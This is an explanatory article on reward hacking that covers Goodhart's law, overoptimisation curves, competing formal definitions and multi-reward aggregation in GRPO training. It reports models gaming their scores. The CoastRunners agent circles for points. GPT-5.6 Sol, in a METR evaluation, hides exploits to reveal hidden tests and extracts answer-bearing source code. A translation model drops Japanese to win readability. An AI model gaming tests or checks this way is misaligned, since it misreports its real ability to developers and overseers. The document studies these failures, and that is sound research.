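# Reward hacking with several objectives or repeated revision against a judge

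## Reward hacking with one reward and one goal

Reward hacking is a failure in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers meant the score to measure. It can occur wherever people train or select a system by a numerical score. Designers can rarely express everything they want in a form a computer can calculate, so they score the system on an approximation. Optimisation then raises the score, whether or not the system gets better at what the designers wanted. Researchers also use the terms specification gaming, reward gaming and overoptimisation, though not always for exactly the same failure.

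### The racing boat

The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post about a computer game called CoastRunners. Players race boats around a course, and most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on those points by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error towards whatever earns more reward. The agent steered into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

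The boat example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, here how to steer at each moment. The points are the *proxy reward*, the score that training actually optimises. Finishing the race well is the *true reward*, the criterion by which the designers would judge the result. The true reward is usually not available during optimisation, so designers use a proxy. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the points would reflect the goal of finishing. The learning algorithm worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) later explained that rewarding the targets had changed the optimal policy, so that going in circles was the best way to play for points.

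With a language model, the policy is a distribution over responses to a prompt, and no game engine counts points, so developers have to get the proxy from somewhere else. They may train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, run a program such as a set of software tests, or ask another language model. A model that scores or criticises outputs in place of a human is a *judge*, and it often works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, usually with weights. A rubric for the boat race might give six points for finishing, three for speed and one for avoiding damage to the boat. That would rule out the lagoon as a winning strategy, but the boat would still be free to ram its rivals off the course, since the rubric doesn't mention them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats human feedback,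 AI judges and automatic tests as lossy compressions of what people want, each of which misses different things.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart described the general principle in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its most quoted wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

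In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also favours cases where noise raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone and gets players who are less good than their height suggested. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit predicts damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a storm. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without improving their learning. *Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. In a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and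 people began to breed cobras to collect it.

The mechanisms often occur together, and real cases can be hard to classify. The boat is probably an extremal case, because hitting more targets is correlated with getting further round the course among people who race normally, but what the boat does in the lagoon is far outside normal racing.

### Why the size of rare errors matters

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact proxy, but it need not be serious, because the harm depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, and ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M. Under a *weak* Goodhart's law, further optimisation of M is useless for the goal, and under a *strong* one it is harmful. Which law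 applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as the error gets larger. If both goal and error follow normal distributions, huge errors are so rare that the goal still contributes substantially to a top score, and the correlation between M and G among the top options fades extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises and then plateaus, which is the weak law. If the error follows a power law, enormous errors remain fairly common. The expected goal then rises at first but falls back to what a random pick would have given, because the highest scores come almost entirely from enormous errors. This is the strong law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. If proxy and goal correlate at 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top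 49 percent can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that the outcome then depends on more than the error's tail. With normal distributions, the goal can keep rising even as the proxy stops correlating with it, a case they call benign. They also construct an example in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a *lighter* tail. Their terms differ slightly from the earlier paper's. Here "strong" means that the goal reaches its minimum, and "weak" that it stays below its maximum.

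The tail of the error distribution affects how well a common safeguard works. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the *base policy*, the policy before optimisation. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence while their true reward is no better than the base policy's. Such a policy nearly always behaves like the base policy, but its rare responses with wildly inflated scores dominate the average reward while adding little to the penalty. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty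 raises the true reward without limit. The rewards that Kwa and colleagues sampled from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which is weak evidence that the errors are too, but they doubt that the errors are independent of the true reward in practice.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how score and goal diverge in a language model. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a *gold judge*, a stronger evaluator that stands in for the true reward and takes no part in the optimisation. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy from the GPT-3 series against each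 proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, reached a peak and fell. *Overoptimisation* is the part of the process beyond that peak. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

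- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α stands for the early gain and β for the strength of the effect that reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the policy is back at its starting gold score, but its proxy score is far higher. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced reward hacking. A KL penalty did no better than stopping early, although the team warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

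The gold score eventually fell as the proxy rose, which would not happen if the two differed only by independent, well-behaved noise. Such noise would only slow the gold score's rise. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, so the reward model gives credit for length, and optimisation carries the policy to lengths at which more words no longer help. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they thought their models too weak to manipulate the reward model, and they warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

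The experiment is old and its models were small by present standards, but the shape of its curves has held up well. According to Wang and colleagues, later researchers found a similar decline in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and others showed that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n-like methods. Reward models that reason before they score did better in validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy optimised against them. The original experiment could not measure how far the gold judge's scores differed from people's judgments, so its curves count a policy as a success if it scored well with the gold judge, even if it would have annoyed its users.

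### When the definition changes the result

When a gold judge is available, the curve shows when reward hacking occurs. Evaluators of a finished system usually have to decide case by case what counts as a hack, and their decisions can change a headline figure enormously. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human would need, not how long the model runs. Here the proxy is passing a software task, and the goal is solving it within the rules.

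METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had run in the same setup. It counts as cheating any case where a model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

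METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. That is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating runs still leaves the time horizon uncertain. The estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and several of the informative long tasks have no data left.

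METR does not call any of the three a robust measurement. None of them is neutral. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as failure assumes that a model that cheated could not have solved the task honestly. To judge what the model could do, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

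### What the ordinary picture holds fixed

METR's figures concern one test and one idea of what passing it should mean. The boat race and the overoptimisation curve also each have one proxy and one goal, which stay fixed while the policy changes. The formal definitions of reward hacking mostly started from the same setup. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that they assume a single metric and that several metrics follow "similar dynamics", but they don't work out that case.

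Developers now depart from this setup in three ways. Many train on several rewards at once, such as correctness, tone and brevity, and combine them with an *aggregation rule* into the one number they optimise. That number can rise while one of the rewards falls. Others have a model revise the same answer many times in response to a judge's feedback. The model's weights never change in such a *refinement loop*, so any drift from the goal happens in the text rather than in a newly trained policy. Still others use *iterated training*, in which they train in rounds and replace the reward model, or rewrite the judge's rubric, between rounds. A higher score in the fifth round may then reflect a better policy, a more lenient judge or a new way of fooling the judge.

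## Choosing a definition to judge by

An evaluator has to know how the formal definitions of reward hacking work with one proxy and one true reward before asking whether they still apply in more complicated cases. Even in this simple case, an evaluator can reach different verdicts on the same system depending on which definition they use.

P(π) is the expected proxy reward of a policy π, meaning its average score over many runs. T(π) is the policy's expected true reward.

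### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed what they call the first formal definition. They start from a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies that a system might adopt. The two rewards are a *hackable pair* if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

In words, switching from π to π′ would raise the score but make the result worse. If the set contains no two such policies, the pair of reward functions is *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to two policies of different quality.

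This definition is appealing because it gives a strong guarantee. If a proxy is unhackable, the expected true reward cannot fall when the expected score rises, however training proceeds. Skalse and colleagues did not want to make assumptions about how training proceeds because reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies and then improves suddenly in ways nobody foresaw.

The paper's main example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It chooses which rooms to clean and earns the sum of their rewards. If the owner values the rooms equally, the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. A designer who rewards only the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0], creates an unhackable pair. The robot can raise its score only by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms, and each extra room is worth at least as much to the owner as a neglected kitchen. If the designer rewards only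 the attic, [1, 0, 0], the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2.

A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring how much more one thing is worth than another. If the rooms are really worth [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues suggest a rough guide: designers can safely leave things out if everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing included. They found no simple general rule, so in practice someone would have to compare every set of rooms with every other.

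### Why almost every proxy fails the test

The robot so far follows a fixed plan. If it can also choose at random, even the [1, 1, 0] proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic on half its runs and does nothing on the rest has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.5. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has an expected proxy reward of 0 and an expected true reward of 1. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the expected proxy reward but halves the expected true reward.

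Skalse and colleagues show that this happens very generally. The reason lies in a policy's *visit counts*, F(s, a), which are the expected number of times it takes each action a in each state s, usually with less weight on later steps. If p(s, a) is the proxy reward for that action in that state, then

P(π) = Σ p(s, a) × F(s, a),

and the same holds for the true reward. So expected reward is linear in the visit counts. For a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, the visit counts are simply the probabilities of the possible answers.

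Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Expected reward is linear in these counts, so the policies with the same expected proxy reward as π lie on a flat sheet through π, and those with the same expected true reward lie on another. If the sheets cross at an angle, some points near π have higher proxy reward but lower true reward than π, and a policy at any of these points makes the pair of rewards hackable. To avoid this, the sheets must coincide. Since they are flat, the two rewards must then rank all policies in the same order or in exactly the opposite order, and the opposite order is hackable.

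The argument works only if the policy set contains an *open subset*, meaning that it contains some policy π and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. By Theorem 1, an unhackable pair on such a set must be either *equivalent*, with both rewards ranking all policies identically, or *trivial*, with one reward giving every policy the same value. Ignoring policies that score badly does not avoid this result, because the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score also contains an open subset. So does the set of almost deterministic policies.

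The theorem may not apply to a finite list of policies, because the list may contain no policy in the gap between the two sheets. As the true reward changes gradually into its exact opposite, two policies on the list must tie before they can swap places in the ranking. The reward function at the first tie is unhackable with respect to the true reward, but not equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that such a reward function exists for any true reward on a finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a linear reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so any two non-trivial rewards must rank the policies in either the same order or exactly opposite orders.

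A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, which is why the robot with a fixed plan can have an unhackable proxy. Ten saved checkpoints of a language model are also a finite set. However, Theorem 2 shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the proxy the developers trained on may still be hackable.

A neural network still in training is harder to classify. It can produce infinitely many policies, but it usually has too few weights to set every action probability independently, so its policies need not contain an open subset. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind allow nontrivial unhackable pairs and others don't. It is more practical to check whether some small change to the weights would raise P and lower T. If so, the pair is hackable on that network's policies, whether or not they contain an open subset.

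### Hackable is not the same as hacked

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "strict, arguably too strict", because any disagreement between the rewards counts, even about policies that training would never find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing score would undervalue a policy that did. They worry more about *simple* policies that are good but score badly. Training may pass through these early on, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then move away from them as the score rises. They suggest counting only disagreements above some margin, or weighting each one by how likely training is to reach it, but leave both ideas to future work.

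They also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the similar criticism that you can't tell from a pair's hackability whether the policy you get will do well or badly.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of the gap. The researchers generated small artificial environments, made proxies by mixing each true reward with a random one in varying proportions, and optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points, although by Theorem 1 nearly all of the proxies formed hackable pairs with the true reward, since they were not equivalent to it.

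The geometry helps explain why most did no such harm. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies, and some corner always has the highest expected reward. A somewhat inaccurate proxy often has its maximum at the same corner as the true reward. Harm becomes possible when the error is large enough to move the proxy's maximum to another corner. These were tiny environments with known rules, so the 19.3 percent is weak evidence of how often a language model would be hacked. It does show that "hackable" is a poor verdict on a finished system, since the term would apply to almost every trained system.

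### Hacking as a step in training

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the same inequalities to something that actually happened. When training replaces π with π′, they say the update *induces reward hacking* if

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

They call this complementary to hackability. A hacking update proves that the two rewards are a hackable pair, but training on a hackable pair may never produce a hacking update. The important difference is that π and π′ are now the actual policies before and after the update. Requiring the proxy to rise adds nothing by itself because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, whenever the two rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, switching from one of those policies to the other raises the proxy in one direction.

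This definition is convenient for someone with a series of saved checkpoints because it needs no base policy or list of hypothetical alternatives. It also identifies the decline after the peak of Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curve, even while the policy is still better than it was at the start.

Its weakness is that the verdict depends on which two checkpoints you compare. A training run could be one update or a million, and a drop in true reward between two neighbouring checkpoints may be noise. Opryshko and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with a safeguard they built. One variant compared the policy before and after every training step and did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time a step changed the agent's behaviour, the agent's own reward estimates were already higher for the hack.

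The version that worked tests the longer-term effect of learning from an experience. When the agent meets a surprising reward, the system trains two copies of it for a number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies with a frozen estimate of future reward and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary training led to reward hacking.

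That procedure replaces the true reward with a learned estimate. To make the estimate good enough, Opryshko and colleagues had to start from data that contained no hacking. They acknowledge that the method would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat if the estimate had already learned to credit the targets. An evaluator who uses this definition has the same problem, because someone still has to work out whether T went down.

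The definition also applies to any proxy, even an absurd one. If a developer trained a system on the exact opposite of the true reward, every successful update would count as hacking, though most people would say the developer had chosen the wrong reward.

### Falling below the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that excludes such cases and sets a threshold for how bad a result has to be, since a policy can be mediocre without having hacked the proxy. They object that under Skalse and colleagues' definition a proxy is unhackable only if it matches the true reward up to scaling, which is too much to expect of any real proxy. Their description of what the definition requires is roughly right for large policy sets, but not for finite ones.

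Their own definition starts from how designers choose a proxy. A designer has some ordinary range of behaviour in mind and picks a score that tracks the goal within that range. In their example, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator help to keep traffic moving. The true goal is to cut total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy is reasonable.

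To make this precise, take a base policy b and look at the states and actions it visits. Let p and t be the proxy and true rewards there, with standard deviations σₚ and σₜ. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if

r = E[ (p − P(b))/σₚ × (t − T(b))/σₜ ] > 0.

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, measured on the base policy's behaviour. *Reward hacking* then occurs when a policy π, optimised for an r-correlated proxy, ends up with

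T(π) < T(b).

The proxy itself is *hackable* if a policy optimal for it falls below the base policy in this way. In the traffic simulator, the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved quickly and average speed rose while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The threshold has a natural meaning, because below it the designers would have been better off not optimising at all. An evaluator can also estimate the quantities the definition requires by having people rate samples of outputs from the base and optimised policies. An imperfect proxy can pass the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' and proves that its own repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense.

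This definition depends heavily on the base policy, however. If the base policy is weak, optimisation can lose most of the true reward it had gained and still stay above the base policy's level. The correlation also describes only the base policy's behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, stress that it places no limit on how bad the true reward can be in states the base policy never visits. Heavy optimisation might take a system into exactly those states.

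### A bound on the loss

The definition comes with a result about how to prevent hacking. The idea is to measure how far the new policy's visit counts, scaled to sum to one, have moved from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues call these scaled counts the *occupancy measure*, μ. They measure the distance by *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = Σ (μ(π) − μ(b))² / μ(b),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Provided that π does nothing that b never does, they prove that

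(T(π) − T(b))/σₜ ≥ (1/r) × [ (P(π) − P(b))/σₚ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

So the true reward improves by at least an amount that depends on the gain in score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. A better correlation makes the penalty smaller.

To prove this, we put both rewards in standard units and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, and its variance under the base policy is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the visit counts by χ² can shift the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond this must come from a gain in true reward.

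If the right-hand side of the bound is above zero, the true reward has risen, but it may not be possible to get it above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy improves on the base policy in both rewards but the bound cannot show it.

They tested the idea by training policies on the proxy minus a penalty, and compared this with the usual KL penalty on action probabilities. The figures below are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

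| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

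Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five environments, so all five count as cases of reward hacking. With the occupancy penalty, the true reward was higher than the base policy's in all five. But each figure uses the penalty strength that worked best for that method, and designers who can't see the true reward would find it harder to pick that strength.

Glucose control shows why it can matter whether the penalty applies to actions or to occupancy. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train models over long conversations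 or with tools.

Chi-squared divergence also penalises behaviour that used to be very rare much more heavily than KL divergence does. If optimisation raises the probability of a response from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only about 0.013, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000. Kwa and colleagues' proof that a KL penalty can fail depends on such rare responses.

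A penalty on distance can also count against good policies, because a large genuine improvement may be as far from the base policy as a hack. Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four gridworlds. They took a safe policy, a hacking policy and one trained on the true reward, and checked whether any penalty strength would rank the last one highest. With a chi-squared penalty and one way of randomising the policies, such a strength existed in every run of one gridworld and in no run of the other three. With another way of randomising them, it existed in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of runs, depending on the gridworld. One of the four was a tomato-watering gridworld like the one where Laidlaw and colleagues had good results. Laidlaw and colleagues trained new policies with the penalty in place, whereas Opryshko and colleagues only ranked finished ones. Still, I would not treat the table above as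 evidence that the penalty allows every good policy.

### The same model under each definition

A small invented case shows how the definitions can disagree. A model answers a question evasively, briefly or at length. The proxy reward for these answers is 0, 8 and 10, and the true reward is 0, 10 and 6, so the proxy gives too much credit for length. Training takes the model through these policies:

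| Policy | Evasive | Brief | Long | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Halfway | 10% | 80% | 10% | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 6 |

The rewards are a hackable pair because they rank the halfway and end policies in opposite orders. The update from halfway to end is a hacking update because the proxy score rises by 2.6 while the true reward falls by the same amount. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the starting policy as the base, no hacking has occurred. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.93, and the final policy, which is also the best possible one for the proxy, earns a true reward of 6, compared with 4.6 for the base policy.

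The last two verdicts depend on which models are compared. An evaluator who saved only the first and last checkpoints would see both rewards rise and find no hacking update. If the developers had taken the halfway model as their base policy, the correlation would still be 0.81, but the true reward would fall from 8.6 to 6, and the final model would count as hacked.

The bound also holds in this case. From the starting policy, χ² is 9 and the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 1.37; the actual gain is 1.4. From the halfway policy, the bound limits the loss to 2.87, and the actual loss is 2.6. Liu and colleagues consider Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case guarantee weak and derive a tighter one, which gives exactly 1.4 from the starting policy. The agreement is this close because the case has only three possible answers.

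Suppose instead that users like long answers, and the true rewards are 0, 6 and 10. The true reward then rises throughout training, from 3.4 to 5.8 to 10, and the model ends up with the best possible policy. Yet the proxy and true rewards are still a hackable pair, because a model that always answers briefly has a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of 6, while one that answers at length 70 percent of the time and evasively otherwise gets 7 on both.

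Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve shows the same disagreement over a whole course of optimisation. Every step past the peak is a hacking update, but by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard the policy has hacked its reward only once it is more than twice as far from the initial policy as it was at the peak.

The right comparison for a finished system is with the base policy if the question is whether optimisation did more harm than good, and with earlier checkpoints if the question is whether the developers should have stopped sooner. Hackability is most useful before training, as a warning that a rising proxy score won't by itself prove that the true reward has improved. As the table shows, all of these definitions assume a single fixed proxy and a single fixed true reward.

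| Definition | Number of rewards | Scalar goal | Policy set or base policy | What may change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable pair (Skalse and colleagues) | Two: one proxy, one true | Yes, but only its ranking of policies matters | A policy set | Nothing: the comparison is between possible policies |
| Hacking update (Opryshko and colleagues) | Two: one proxy, one true | Yes, but only to tell which of two policies is better | Neither: the policies before and after an update | The policy |
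| True reward below the base policy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Two: one proxy, one true | Yes, with numerical values for the correlation | A base policy | The policy, but not the base policy |

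## When several rewards are combined into one score

When developers train a model on several rewards, the rule for combining them becomes part of the proxy. A poor rule can make the model worse at its main task even if each reward measures something the developers want.

Suppose a model answers maths questions and earns one reward for a correct answer and another for a brief one. Each reward is either 1 or 0, so a response has four possible outcomes. Common aggregation rules score them like this:

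| Aggregation rule | Wrong, long | Wrong, brief | Correct, long | Correct, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constraint | 0 | ν | 1 | 1 + ν |
| Gating | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Per-reward normalisation | varies | varies | varies | varies |

The constraint rule sets a target, such as brief answers to half of all questions. Its weight ν rises while the model misses the target and falls once the model meets it. *Gating* gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. *Per-reward normalisation* rescales each reward by how much it varies among several responses to the same question, then adds the results. A response's score therefore depends on the other responses, so the row for this method has no fixed numbers.

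### Why the most variable reward dominates a sum

Most experiments on these rules use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes GRPO as one of two methods that dominate current training of language models. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, perhaps eight, and the aggregation rule scores each one. GRPO then calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group mean replaces the learned value function that other methods use to estimate how much reward to expect (*Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, 2026). A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard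 deviation.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that this procedure favours whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ / σ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. In their simulation, two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The sum then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training would follow the second reward almost exclusively, although both have the same weight. Their method, MO-GRPO, subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by that reward's own standard deviation before adding. Both correlations become 1/√2, about 0.71.

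They tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (a learned measure called BLEURT) and one for readability. The readability reward varied more. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives, it replied with a simpler sentence in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99.

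The table gives each reward before training, after GRPO and after MO-GRPO. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini, used as a gold judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's.

| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Judge prefers GRPO | Judge prefers MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.86 / 0.76 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.74 / 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
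| Llama | 0.65 / 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.90 / 0.69 | 35.6% | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models, while MO-GRPO lowered neither. With Qwen, MO-GRPO hardly changed either reward, yet the judge preferred its translations in 88.8 percent of comparisons. Either the translations improved in ways that neither reward measures, or the judge is unreliable. Ichihara and colleagues had no human ratings to check the judge against.

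Better rewards also solved much of the problem. After ordinary GRPO, 68.7 percent of the Llama model's translations into Chinese were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 percent before training and 5.6 percent after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, the GRPO figure fell to 1.2 percent. The judge then preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 71.5 percent of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0 percent. In the Japanese test, dividing by standard deviations estimated in advance worked almost as well as MO-GRPO, so putting the rewards on a sensible scale seems to matter more than normalising them within each group.

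### What GDPO changes

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same method by addressing a different problem with GRPO. Suppose a group has two responses and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the first response earns neither. If the second earns one reward, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it earns both, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO normalises each reward before adding them, so a response that earns both gets 1.41. It then normalises the totals across the whole training batch, which keeps them from growing as developers add rewards.

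GDPO's first step is the same as MO-GRPO's. The advantages within each group already average zero, so the batch step only multiplies them by a common factor. Results for one method should therefore largely carry over to the other. GDPO also preserves less information than the GDPO paper suggests. The paper says the method would still produce a training signal when the first two of three responses earn one reward and the third earns the other. With equal weights it doesn't, because the two normalised rewards cancel exactly.

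GDPO did better than GRPO in most of their tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to use software tools had an average accuracy of 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a separate comparison, with different rewards, that changed only whether the rewards were added or normalised first. Peak accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, was 73.0 percent with normalising first and 69.4 percent with adding first.

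But normalisation has drawbacks. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread in rewards makes GRPO's updates noisier. The proof covers a single reward, but a method that normalises every reward separately would presumably have this problem more often. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can interfere with each other. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correction for correlated rewards that can be added to GDPO, but does not claim that it always helps.

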